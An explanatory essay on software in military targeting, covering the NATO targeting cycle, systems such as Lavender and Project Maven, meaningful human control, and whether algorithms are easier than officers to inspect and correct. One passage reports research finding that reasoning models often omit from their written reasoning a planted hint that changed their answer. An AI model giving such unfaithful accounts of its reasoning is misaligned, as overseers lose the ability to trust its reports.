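# People and machines in lethal targeting: transparency, correction and meaningful human control

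## How a strike is decided and where machines take part

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, decide how, and check the results. They now use software in most of this process, including to search drone video for vehicles, rank possible targets, propose weapons and estimate how many civilians a bomb would harm. Some weapons can finish an attack with no further human input. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the adoption of such tools as a global phenomenon that extends to decisions about whom to target and how to weigh harm to civilians.

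Supporters argue that people can inspect and correct an algorithm more readily than a person's judgement. Critics reply that nobody can fully state the aims of a war in terms a machine can compute, and that the data may be wrong or falsified by an enemy. Both claims concern particular steps in a long procedure. Much of the public debate is only about the last step, the release of the weapon. Ekelhof (2018) argues in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* that this focus misses most of the steps where people exercise or lose control.

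### One planned strike

Western forces use a targeting cycle, a series of steps for finding, checking, approving, attacking and reassessing targets. NATO's version has six phases. A commander sets objectives, and staffs develop a list of targets that would help achieve them. Specialists match weapons to the targets and estimate civilian harm, and the commander approves and assigns the targets. Units then plan and carry out the attacks, and analysts assess the results, which may change the objectives. In practice the phases overlap, and staffs go back and forth between them.

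A targeting officer's slides (Van Hoofstat, 2017) include a sample target sheet for a headquarters. Disabling it should weaken a force that attacks civilians in Tripoli. The evidence comes from human informants and intercepted signals. The proposed weapon is a Mk-82, a 500-pound bomb, and the only restriction listed is that the attack must take place at night.

Analysts first have to find the headquarters. They begin by studying how the enemy's command posts, depots and communication lines depend on one another, which Ekelhof reports can take many months. Trained people are scarce. NATO members have run out of prepared targets within days or weeks of starting an operation, and when she wrote, one drone's video feed occupied at least three technicians, while analysts got through only 10 to 15 percent of the footage. Project Maven, a US programme begun in 2017, therefore set out to have software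 label objects and activity in drone video. Newer platforms combine many sources. Palantir, an American software company, advertises that its MetaConstellation platform draws on satellites, radar and social media posts, though Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stop Saying "AI"* that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny. Analysts still decide what to look for and judge what the software flags, but they may never see what it passes over.

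Identification means establishing what the object is. Image-recognition software can learn the shape of a tank, but deciding whether a building is a headquarters, or whether a man belongs to an armed group, requires inference from conduct. Software is used for this too. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) describes systems that estimate a person's links with a terrorist organisation, or his seniority in it, from his contacts. Press reports describe Israel's Lavender as a system that marks people. An analyst should then check any such estimate against other evidence, such as the informants and intercepts on the Tripoli sheet.

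Vetting means checking that the intelligence is correct and that the target still does what the analysts believe it does. Intelligence can go out of date. In Ekelhof's example, insurgents use a hospital as a command post, but a week later they may have left and local people may have returned. Software can attach a confidence level and a list of sources to each target, as in the imagined strike in Rosen and Anderson-Samways's *AI Decision Support Systems*. But a high confidence level means little if all the sources repeat one old report, and it takes a person with some time to find that out. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) publicized a Pentagon manual warning that carelessness in developing targets can, in extreme cases, have strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies.

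Lawyers ask whether the attack would be legal. International humanitarian law, the law of conduct in war, determines against whom a force may use arms and in what circumstances, as the ICRC (the International Committee of the Red Cross) explains. Three duties matter most here:

- Distinction is the duty to attack only combatants and military objects. Civilians keep their protection unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.
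- Proportionality forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the expected military advantage. A lawful attack may therefore kill civilians, even foreseeably, and an attack on a genuine military target may be unlawful.
- Precautions in attack are practical steps: verify the target, choose the weapon and the hour that spare civilians, warn them where circumstances permit, and call the attack off if the facts change.

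On the Tripoli sheet, distinction depends on whether the building is a working headquarters, and the night-only rule is a precaution. Nadibaidze and colleagues list assessing the lawfulness of targets among the possible uses of AI, but a legal adviser still gives the legal opinion. According to an essay in War on the Rocks, under British doctrine that adviser addresses only whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should.

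Militaries have relied on software for years to estimate civilian harm. Ekelhof names one such program, DCiDE, and another, the Capability Analysis Tool, that predicts what a given weapon will do to a given target. Van Hoofstat's slides show five levels of estimate. The first four correspond to distances that shrink from 500 metres to 20, and the fifth is an estimate of casualties. The slides place the Tripoli headquarters at level five, with the entry "D:250, N:12", which presumably means 250 casualties by day and 12 by night. A program can calculate such numbers from blast effects, building types and population figures, but it does not determine whether 12 casualties would be excessive. The estimate also depends on how well people collected the population figures.

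The commander is responsible for approving targets. At NATO's targeting board, he or she hears legal, political and military advisers and then approves the target, rejects it or suspends it, for instance for lack of intelligence. Under the US doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018), some sensitive targets go up to the President or the Secretary of Defense. By this stage, software may have ranked the list and drafted the options. In Rosen and Anderson-Samways' example, the target prepares to move, and an analyst asks the software for new options using only the forces already in position. The software returns a weapon with a larger blast radius and a new harm estimate. An officer, a commander and a lawyer then weigh the risk of escape against the risk to civilians and choose among the options the software produced.

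The attack repeats the sequence on a smaller scale: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Software keeps sensors on the target and guides the weapon. A person confirms that the scene matches the plan and releases the weapon, and can abort while time remains.

Analysts assess a strike by comparing images from before and after it, and image-recognition software can help. The images may clearly show a crater but not civilians under a collapsed roof, and Ekelhof notes that finding out may require people on the ground. The Joint Chiefs allow days, weeks or months to learn whether a strike had the effect the commander wanted. This delay matters for any claim about learning from errors, because a force has to discover a mistake before it can correct it.

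### Seconds instead of days

A missile at twice the speed of sound covers ten kilometres in about fifteen seconds, which is too little time for a board to review the decision to fire. Air-defence systems such as the Phalanx gun on American ships, the Patriot missile battery and Israel's Iron Dome can therefore search, detect, evaluate, track, fire and check the result by themselves. People decide beforehand which threats the system should engage and when to switch it to automatic. Ekelhof leaves these weapons out of her analysis because self-defence involves no elaborate targeting process.

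Time-sensitive targets fall between the two. Planners prepare for a strike on a mobile missile launcher, for example, but forces can attack it only once somebody finds it.

Planned strikes may be moving towards the fast end. The War on the Rocks essay calculates about 86 seconds per decision from the widely cited figure of a thousand strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war between the United States and Iran. This is an average rather than a measured decision time, since teams work in parallel and staffs may have prepared many of the targets long before. Still, it is hard to see how anyone could go through all the steps above from scratch for each strike at that rate.

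### Kinds of system, and the loop

A decision-support system is software that gathers data and recommends or ranks targets, while a person decides whether to attack. Wood and colleagues trace such systems to the 1970s, when they relied on complex decision trees; newer ones learn patterns from large amounts of data. Nadibaidze and colleagues sort them by whether they describe data already collected, make predictions or recommend actions, though one system can do all three.

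An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Moyes (2019) describes it in *Target profiles* as a chain of sensor, analysis and force with no human engagement along the way.

International forums have no agreed definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The US Department of Defense's policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has its own definitions and covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways object that it leaves out decision support. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and treats the software that selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered an update of the department's policy within 90 days.

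A second set of terms describes a person's position relative to the "loop", the repeating cycle of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, nothing happens until a person acts, as when the commander approves the Tripoli headquarters. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it, as when a sailor supervises a Phalanx in automatic mode. With a human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after launch. The Israeli Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives onto radar transmitters, can work this way. A person still chooses to launch it, and Roorda (2015) argues in *NATO's Targeting Process* that this choice of when and how to use the weapon is the critical human decision.

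These labels describe a person's position in the process but not how well the person does the job. Nadibaidze and colleagues note that people both in and on the loop may end up approving decisions without examining them. A decision also usually involves more than one operator and one machine. Human-machine teaming means dividing the tasks of one decision between people and software that act on each other's outputs. It can involve several programs and several staffs, each working from what the last one passed on.

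Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that an unpublished April 2026 revision of US targeting doctrine also envisages a shift from systems in which humans initiate actions (in the loop) to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor (on the loop). The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. That can be true even if the revision is reported accurately, because the response describes current practice and the passage in the revision is about the future.

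### Control, and two ways of being wrong

Meaningful human control requires that people have enough information, time and power to decide on an attack and be accountable for it. States disagree about what this involves, including whether it should apply to the weapon, to each attack or to the whole targeting process. According to Digital Watch's *The human element in decisions about the use of force* (2020), most states agree that it must be more than a chance to abort at the last moment.

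A force can mistakenly attack a protected person or object, or it can miss a lawful target, which may then go on to kill. Reducing one error tends to increase the other, and even a small error rate can produce many wrong names when civilians far outnumber fighters. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 fighters live among 99,000 civilians, and that a program flags 90 percent of the fighters and 1 percent of the civilians. It flags 900 fighters and 990 civilians, so more than half of the names on the list are wrong. A stricter setting that flags one civilian in a thousand cuts the wrong names to 99, but if it catches only 60 percent of the fighters, it misses 400, up from 100.

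The person who reads the list can add errors or remove them. Automation bias means following machine advice more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting machine advice that is at least as good as the alternative. Each can lead to more than one kind of mistake. An officer with automation bias may attack a school that the software marked as a depot, or overlook a real depot because the software didn't mark it. An officer who distrusts the software may dismiss a correct warning that civilians are present.

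### The question and the evidence

Does using software in these decisions make it easier or harder for people to prevent wrongful attacks and to answer for the attacks they make? The answer depends partly on transparency, which is how much someone can find out about what led to a decision. This varies with who is looking and when. An engineer reading the logs a year later can learn things that an officer with one minute before a strike cannot. Correctability, a separate property, is how reliably and quickly people can remove a known error so that it does not recur. Critics point to the difficulty of objective specification, which means stating in terms a system can compute what it should achieve and what losses are acceptable. They also point to data manipulation, which means deliberately altering what a system learns from or observes so that it errs.

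The evidence on all this comes in several kinds, and none of them covers the whole targeting cycle.

- Tests of models can show how software errs on inputs that the testers chose, hostile ones included, but they usually leave out the staff around it.
- Experiments with soldiers and civilians can show whether people follow, resist or check machine advice when the experimenter knows the right answer. Nobody dies if they get it wrong.
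- Accident investigations can reconstruct a failure minute by minute from logs and witnesses, for the failures that somebody investigated.
- Press and forensic reporting can reach systems that militaries keep secret, often through anonymous sources whom outsiders cannot check.
- Strike records can show what a force attacked and sometimes whom it killed, though rarely what part the software played.

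## The claim that algorithms are easier to inspect and correct than people

The most careful version of this argument comes from discrimination law. An employer may not reject applicants for their race or sex, but a court that hears a complaint has to work out the manager's reasons. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, argued that this is easier when a program selects applicants, because investigators can examine what went into the program and experiment on it. Kovite (2019), a US Army reserve lawyer, made a similar claim about war in *I, Black Box*, writing that if research on self-explaining AI succeeds, machine decisions may be more transparent than human thought and "therefore more correctable".

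Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. People often cannot say accurately why they decided as they did, even when they are honest.
2. Investigators can log what a program received and returned, rerun it with one input changed, and count its errors over thousands of cases. They cannot do this to a person.
3. When engineers repair a program, the repair reaches every copy, whereas an army has to retrain its people one at a time.
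4. So a force that uses software in its targeting decisions will find its mistakes more easily and repeat them less often.

The conclusion follows only if the first three claims hold for the kind of software armies actually use and the kind of decision officers make.

### What people can say about their own decisions

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed many psychology experiments and concluded that people often cannot report what influenced a judgement. When asked for their reasons, they tend to name a cause that sounds plausible. In one experiment, subjects wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had chosen freely to do so came to agree with what they had written. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and reported no change. Similarly, an officer interviewed after a strike may sincerely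 misremember how sure he was.

In another experiment that Kovite describes, students memorised pairs of words. When the experimenters then asked them to name a detergent, students who had seen "ocean-moon" said Tide about twice as often as the others. These students explained their answer by the look of the box or their mothers' habits, and none of them mentioned the words they had memorised.

A Swedish group later found a way to produce explanations that had to be wrong. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces, asked which face was more attractive, then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. On three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. People noticed only about a quarter of these switches. Otherwise, they explained a choice they had not made, for instance by saying that they liked earrings.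 Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared what people said about real and switched choices and found very few differences, so a listener would have had little basis for telling them apart.

The participants in these experiments chose among faces and detergents, and they didn't have to defend their choices to a superior. Nisbett and Wilson also held that people's reports tend to be accurate when the influence was easy to notice and is a plausible cause. Other psychologists have argued that people have more access to their reasoning than the 1977 article allowed. An officer who approves the Tripoli headquarters as a target because informants and intercepts place a command staff there is citing influences of this kind, and they are recorded in the file. A soldier who fires within two seconds at a man who seemed threatening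 is much more like the students in the detergent experiment.

Kovite seems to apply the psychology too broadly in discussing Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged in 1983 that a warning of five American missiles was false. Petrov said that a first strike with five missiles made no sense, that the warning system was new, and that ground radar did not confirm the warning. He also mentioned a funny feeling in his gut, and Kovite concludes that this feeling probably influenced him more than his reasons did. But people's reports of their reasons are most likely to be right when those reasons are noticeable and plausible, as Petrov's were.

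### The hiring managers and the health algorithm

In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People*, Mullainathan (2019) compared two studies of racial bias that he had co-authored. In the first, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés, half of which were randomly given distinctively Black names. Résumés with white names received 50 percent more callbacks. The study took months of faxing and waiting, and it produced only an average, so it could not show that any particular firm had discriminated. It also did not identify a remedy, and he writes that training against implicit bias appears to have a modest effect at best.

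The other study, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial program that American hospitals use to pick patients for extra care. It used the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at one academic hospital. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. The program predicted the cost of a patient's care, which the hospital used as a measure of need. American health care spends less on a Black patient than on an equally sick white one, so the program rated Black patients as healthier than they were. Removing the bias would raise Black patients' share of the extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. According to Mullainathan, both the researchers and the manufacturer soon built prototypes that would do so.

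Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias because they could compare the program's output with diagnoses and laboratory results, which showed how sick each patient really was. Mullainathan describes this work as the equivalent of asking the program about one patient after another, hundreds of thousands of times, but that description omits the health data that made the answers informative. The program does not use a patient's race, so changing the race and running it again would not have changed the output. Obermeyer and colleagues call such access rare, since companies usually keep these programs closed to outsiders. A comparable study of Israel's Lavender would need a reliable list of who was a militant, covering both the people it marked and the people it passed over.

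Hiring software is a less clear-cut example than the health program. Manish Raghavan, a Cornell computer scientist who led a study of public material from 19 vendors, told Fortune (2019) that vendors may be right that their customers' diversity numbers are rising, but that recommending more people does not guarantee recommending the right ones. A vendor can improve the number it measures without showing that its selections got better. Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) divided the field into "bias-fixers", who then held the majority view, and "bias-blockers", who saw no place for AI in some high-stakes decisions.

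Kleinberg and colleagues themselves attach strict conditions to the argument. They distinguish the program that scores applicants from the one that builds it from past data. The second program must be given an explicit objective, such as finding the salespeople who will bring in the most revenue. Investigators can look up that objective, whereas they have to guess at a manager's. But they can do so only if the law requires companies to store the objective, the training data and everything else that went into the program. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that without such rules, discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now.

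### The military versions

The roboticist Ron Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons could obey the law of war better than soldiers do. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller list six of his reasons, most of which concern performance. For example, a robot need not protect itself, so it can gather more information before it fires, and it feels neither fear nor hatred. One reason concerns inspection. A robot that works alongside soldiers could report their violations, and nobody could persuade it not to. That would be valuable, though somebody would still have to keep the report and give it to an investigator.

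In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller argues that critics of these weapons imagine a soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and acts as he intends. The paper counters this picture with many experiments on real people. In one, American cadets mistook tools for guns more often after they had seen pictures of Middle Eastern men in traditional clothing. In another, Patriot operators judged whether aircraft on their screens were friendly, and a misleading cue swayed them more when it came early in the aircraft's track than when it came late. Such findings are mainly about accuracy, but the Patriot experiment also bears on inspection. Researchers had to stage an experiment to discover that the order of the cues mattered to the operators, whereas engineers could test software by feeding it the same cues in every possible order.

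Heller adds that an autonomous weapon does not decide anything, because it carries out targeting rules that people gave it. He concedes that people may not have foreseen how it would respond to each situation. His description fits a program with written rules better than one that learned its rules from examples, because nobody wrote the learned rules.

Kovite relies on two American mistakes in Afghanistan, one of them from 2011. Soldiers saw a group of figures digging and moving rocks, at least one of whom seemed to have a weapon slung across the back, and the commander called in an air attack. The figures were girls who were cutting grass with sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. Enemy fighters had attacked the soldiers in that area every day of the previous week, and Kovite thinks the fresh memory of those attacks made them see danger. In her view, a well-designed algorithm would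 have given more weight to longer-term data and picked up other signs. That may be true, but nobody has tested one on that scene. Trabucco and Heller discuss a very similar scene, in which the attacker has to identify the clothing, insignia, activity and tools correctly. They suspect that machines might eventually do better, but concede that settling the question would require research that does not yet exist.

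The other mistake was the American attack on a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which killed about 40 people. One of the aircrew had asked whether the people outside the building might be civilians. A man on the ground replied that the Taliban controlled the compound, so the people there were hostile. Kovite rightly calls this reasoning tautological and thinks a machine unlikely to make the same mistake. But the case also shows that people can be fairly easy to inspect, because the exchange survives word for word and anyone who reads it can find the flaw without knowing what either man was thinking.

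### Four meanings of "transparent"

A person who calls a decision transparent may mean that someone recorded the inputs, that someone can follow the computation, that someone can test it by changing the inputs, or that the people affected get reasons they can contest. A decision can be transparent in some of these senses but not others, and which ones apply varies by system.

| | Record of inputs | Account of the computation | Test by changing inputs | Reasons to contest |
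|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Complete, if someone stores it | Readable, but hard to follow when thousands of rules interact | Cheap and exact | The rule itself, if the force discloses it |
| Trained image classifier | Image, score and software version | Every number visible, few of them meaningful | Cheap, though altered images can be unrealistic | A label and a score |
| Language model | Prompt, documents, settings and model version | Partial, after laborious research | Cheap, but answers can vary between runs | Fluent text that may omit what changed the answer |
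| Officer | Files and radio traffic, without memories or mood | None | Only in staged experiments, mostly on groups | Yes, and others can cross-examine |

A simple program might have only one rule, which is to treat an object as a threat if it flies towards the ship faster than a set speed. An investigator can read the rule, look up the logged speed and see why the program fired. Real programs have many rules, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that people cannot in general work out what a program will do by reading its code, so someone has to run it to find out.

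Training an image classifier means adjusting a very large set of numbers, rather than writing rules, until the program's labels match those on the example pictures. Engineers can read every number and learn almost nothing. They can, however, cover part of a picture and see whether the score changes. If the program still reports a tank after they cover the tank, but not after they cover the snow around it, it was relying on the snow. Neither these engineers nor the health researchers needed to follow the computation. This is a problem for Kovite's "therefore", because people can correct a system they cannot explain, provided they can measure what it gets wrong.

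Researchers in a field called interpretability have started to trace parts of the computation inside language models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it had done the sum, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. The researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a short prompt could take hours to analyze, and few officers would have that much time before a strike.

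The model's own written reasoning would be a much quicker source, if it were reliable. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using a design much like that of the detergent experiment. They gave models multiple-choice questions and planted a hint in some of the prompts, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did so 39 percent of the time. Both models have since had successors, for which the percentages may differ.

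Kovite expected that explainable AI, if done correctly, would lack the human habit of giving reasons that hide the real ones. The evidence has gone against that expectation, at least for written reasoning. But the same experiment supports the argument in another way, because the researchers could put one question to one model with and without the hint and see the answer change. Nobody can erase a student's memory and ask about the detergent again. An army could run a similar test on a model that summarises intelligence by changing a man's home town in the report, running the model a hundred times on each version, and counting how often it calls him a threat. The army would have to keep the exact version of the model, since an updated one might answer differently.

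Wood (2026) writes in *AI, Trust, and Teaming* that a system that gives explanations can remain as opaque in practice as one that doesn't, and that a wrong explanation may damage trust more than no explanation. Finding out whether explanations help the operator who reads them during an operation requires experiments.

### Objections and replies

Unlike a program, an officer can face a court martial. Questioning an officer also reveals things that no log contains, such as whether the officer knew about a clinic next to the target or who was pressing for a quick answer. Heller replies that people stay answerable for an autonomous weapon because they decide what kinds of targets it attacks. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, doubt that choosing a category of target beforehand amounts to deciding on a particular death, especially since Heller admits that nobody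 can know in advance every target the weapon will engage. Their objection seems right, but it has less force against decision-support software, where an army can have both a logged program and an officer who answers for the attack. Kleinberg and colleagues note that, with proper records, investigators could also see each case in which a person overrode the program.

Secrecy is a more serious problem for the claim. Mullainathan wanted stored data and a well-funded regulator with trained auditors, and he conceded that the United States had no such arrangement even for civilian programs. Armies have a further reason to hide their programs, since an enemy who learned what the software looks for could evade it. Supporters can correctly reply that armies also classify what officers say to each other, but then only the force's own engineers and investigators gain from the added transparency. A bereaved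 family in Tripoli would see neither the software's log nor the minutes of the officers' meeting, and a court might not either.

Another claim is that a repair reaches every copy of a system, but a repair can also introduce new errors. If engineers retrain a classifier that mistakes sickles for rifles, using several thousand more pictures of farmers, numbers can change throughout the network. The new version may then mistake some rifles for sickles, or do worse on an unrelated type of truck. Changing one written rule usually has narrower effects. Engineers can check for new errors by running the new version on a stored set of old cases before anyone uses it, which works to the extent that those cases resemble the next battle. Someone also has to make the repair, and at Minab, in Iran, a record stayed uncorrected.

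The contrast with people is also weaker than proponents suppose, because an army does not always have to retrain its soldiers one at a time. A commander can forbid attacks on a certain kind of building, and the order can reach every unit within hours. But an order cannot change how a frightened soldier perceives a shape in the dark, and training may not help much either. According to Heller, lessons in statistical reasoning have had some success with simple tasks, but researchers have not fully tested them in complex settings.

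Copies of a program also share its errors. The health program had affected roughly a hundred million people by Mullainathan's account. Suppose, again with invented figures, that every officer and every copy of a program misjudges two buildings in a hundred. Two officers will mostly misjudge different buildings, so the second can catch many of the first one's errors, but a second copy of the program, given the same data, will catch none. An enemy who discovers a kind of building that the program misjudges can also exploit the error wherever the program is used. But an error that recurs in the same form is easier to notice, if someone is keeping track of errors.

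Some philosophers think the demand for transparency is itself unfair. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue that critics hold software to a standard that no human decision-maker meets. People explain a decision by citing what they believed and wanted, and nobody asks them to describe what their neurons were doing. Similar explanations, they conclude, should be enough for algorithms. Wood likewise argues that people are opaque and that others trust them anyway. He compares a person working with an opaque military system to a dog handler, who relies on training and familiarity and has no insight into the animal's mind.

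The charge of a double standard is fair against anyone who demands a full account of the computation. It is less convincing against someone who asks for reasons that can be contested, because officers give such reasons and a classifier's score doesn't provide one. The dog handler is also better placed than many users of targeting software, because he sees the dog's mistakes, while an officer working from a ranked list may never learn which names were wrong.

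Schwarz and Renic's main objection is that Heller compares real soldiers with an ideal machine. They accept that soldiers are biased, and they agree with him that having a human supervisor on the loop does not solve the problem. He cites a company's own figure of 94.78 percent accuracy to show how well computers recognise objects, and a promotional video to show that they can recognise guns. The video is for a product that looks for concealed weapons in shopping malls and hotels. Neither source is much of a guide to performance on a battlefield, where smoke, camouflage and unfamiliar equipment all differ from the training data. Heller could reply that machines will improve, since his claim is partly a forecast, but Schwarz and Renic call that expectation an article of faith.

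Schwarz and Renic have the stronger case on present performance. The argument about inspection can still hold, because a program that performs badly may be easy to expose. Exposing it would take trials in warlike conditions, run by someone who isn't selling it. Trabucco and Heller call for such research and say that no one has systematically compared soldiers with autonomous weapons. Schwarz and Renic also raise an objection that no trial could answer. They hold that only a person can grasp the meaning of killing, and that Heller turns war into an engineering problem when he treats the soldier as a faulty component. Someone who agrees with them could accept every premise about logging and repair and still refuse to let a machine make the decision to kill.

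### Which systems fit the argument

The claim holds best for hand-written rules. If a program estimates blast damage from the weapon, the distance and the type of building, an investigator can read the rule, rerun the case and change one line, and the change will mostly do what the engineer expects. But many targeting judgements cannot be reduced to such rules. Nobody has a formula for identifying a headquarters, and a program that works exactly as its makers intended can still produce bad results if they chose the wrong objective, as the hospitals did with cost.

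Image classifiers can be tested, as the claim assumes, but testers can count errors only when they know the right answers. They know them for tanks on a training range, but armies often don't know them for people they have killed. A repair spreads to every copy that receives the update, but each repair requires new tests.

The premise that self-reports are unreliable also counts against language models. An army that files a model's written reasons as the explanation for a strike could be making the same mistake as an investigator who believed the students' explanations about the detergent. Rerunning the model with altered inputs gives better evidence, provided that the army has kept the model and documents it used.

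The benefit of being able to inspect and correct software depends on the human decision it replaces or assists. In a planned strike, most of the staff's reasons are already written down and other people have debated them before the attack, so logging what a program does probably brings only a modest gain. The argument is stronger for decisions made in seconds, because the person may not know why they fired and a log of the sensor data could be the only good evidence.

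## Turning the aims and laws of war into something a machine can compute

A log can show whether a program followed its makers' instructions, but not whether those instructions were right. In war, the right instructions are hard to write because a commander may want to weaken the enemy, spare civilians, keep the support of allies and end the fighting soon, and has no formula for how much of one aim to give up for another.

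### Prediction and judgment

Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. They use "prediction" to mean inferring missing information from available information, so it includes recognising a tank in a photograph as well as forecasting where it will be tomorrow. Judgment means deciding what the possible outcomes are worth. Machine learning has made prediction easy, and they argue that this makes judgment more valuable, much as cheaper bread raises the demand for butter.

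Deciding whether to attack the headquarters in Tripoli requires predicting whether a command staff works there and how many people would die in a night attack. It also requires judging whether disabling the headquarters is worth 12 deaths.

If people can state beforehand exactly which conditions call for which action, a machine can apply that one judgment to thousands of cases. In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2021) expect this to work in logistics and administration, where goals are clear and data plentiful, but add that an army at war may lack both good data and clear judgment. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise*, Brenner (2025) similarly concludes that AI will improve short-term political forecasts but that nobody can rely on it for judgment.

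The split is useful, though Goldfarb and Lindsay apply it a little too neatly to targeting. They give targeting errors as their example of what happens when the goal is clear and the data are poor. That fits a weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank. But identifying a fighter also requires judging how much certainty is enough, and better data would not settle that.

In *Artificial Intelligence Effecting Human Decisions to Kill*, Schuller, a US Marine Corps officer at the Naval War College, contrasts the instructions "do not kill more than five civilians" and "do the right thing". A machine can check the number in the first, provided it can recognise a civilian. For the second, engineers would need proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what they care about. His everyday example is YouTube, which can easily count clicks. If the company wanted to show people what they ought to see,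 it might track whether searches for racist slogans were falling, but fewer searches would not mean less racism. The hospitals that used cost as a measure of need had the same problem.

Schuller claimed that AI would need numerical goals for the foreseeable future, based on a 2018 interview with researchers at OpenAI. Language models can now return a plausible plan when told to "do the right thing". This makes the instruction easier to give, but the plan doesn't show how the model would weigh one death against another. People still have to test that and decide which answers would be acceptable.

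### Who counts as a fighter

Schuller's easy case is an unmanned submarine that hunts other submarines. It uses sounds, signals and movements to estimate the probability that an object it has detected is an enemy submarine, and attacks if that probability exceeds a cutoff that people have set. Fixed rules could make it hold fire in a harbour or near an unidentified vessel. He thinks such a machine could reasonably comply with the duty of distinction, because there are few civilians at that depth and the object either is an enemy submarine or isn't.

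A machine can't identify members of an armed group by sound, so it has to use other data. Wood and colleagues write that Israel's Lavender system reportedly combines records of phone calls and messages, social media connections and frequent changes of residence into a risk score for each person. This account comes mainly from reporters' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

Each proxy could fail. One based on phone contact with fighters could flag a fighter's mother or doctor and miss a commander who uses couriers. A journalist may have more militants among his online contacts than most militants do. People in hiding change address often, but so do families who have lost their homes to bombing, so this proxy probably becomes less accurate as a war goes on.

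Last month's phone records are weak evidence of whether a civilian is taking a direct part in the fighting today, or whether a fighter has since surrendered. Software trained on a list that intelligence officers compiled learns to pick out people who resemble anyone on it, even those the officers listed by mistake. Where an armed movement also runs ministries, the officers have to decide whether a clerk on its payroll belongs on the list.

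### What "90 percent accurate" leaves out

Suppose a hypothetical city has 100,000 men, of whom 2,000 are fighters and 98,000 are civilians. A classifier flags 90 percent of the fighters and correctly clears 95 percent of the civilians. It therefore flags 1,800 fighters and 4,900 civilians, so only 27 percent of the men it flags are fighters. If it cleared 99.5 percent of the civilians, it would flag 490 of them, and the share of fighters would rise to 79 percent.

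The seller could truthfully say that both versions find 90 percent of fighters. The seller could also say that the worse version classifies about 95 percent of all men correctly. A program that flagged nobody would score higher, at 98 percent, because 98 percent of the men aren't fighters.

An officer reviewing a name needs to know how likely the man is to be a fighter, and that depends on how common fighters are where the army uses the software. In a camp of 1,000 men, half of them fighters, the worse version would flag 450 fighters and 25 civilians, so about 95 percent of the names would be right. An army that tested the program in the camp and then used it in the city would be badly misled about how many of the names were right. Lavender reportedly erred in about 10 percent of cases, but readers can't interpret that figure without knowing which group of people it refers to.

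Going from 95 to 99.5 percent while still finding 90 percent of the fighters takes a better classifier or better data. If the army only raises the threshold, the score above which the program flags a man, the program might find just half of the fighters.

| | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Share of flagged who are fighters | All men classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier, lenient threshold | 1,800 | 4,900 | 27% | 94.9% |
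| Original classifier, strict threshold | 1,000 | 490 | 67% | 98.5% |
| Better classifier | 1,800 | 490 | 79% | 99.3% |
| Program that flags nobody | 0 | 0 | n/a | 98.0% |

With the original classifier, the strict threshold keeps 4,410 more civilians off the list than the lenient one, but it also drops 800 fighters. An army that keeps the lenient threshold therefore accepts between five and six wrongly listed civilians for every extra fighter it lists, even if no one in the army has calculated that ratio.

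A little decision theory shows what is being chosen. Let p be the probability that a man is a fighter, B the benefit of attacking a fighter and C the harm of attacking a civilian, measured on the same scale. On these terms an attack does more good than harm if

p × B > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

Someone who thinks that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as killing a fighter is good should attack only if the probability that the target is a fighter is above 90 percent. Someone who weighs the two equally would attack at 51 percent. Surveillance data can't supply these weights, B and C, which are payoffs in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense. The formula is crude because it leaves out bystanders and the option of waiting, and a program's score may not be a true probability. The law doesn't set the threshold either. The 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions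 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

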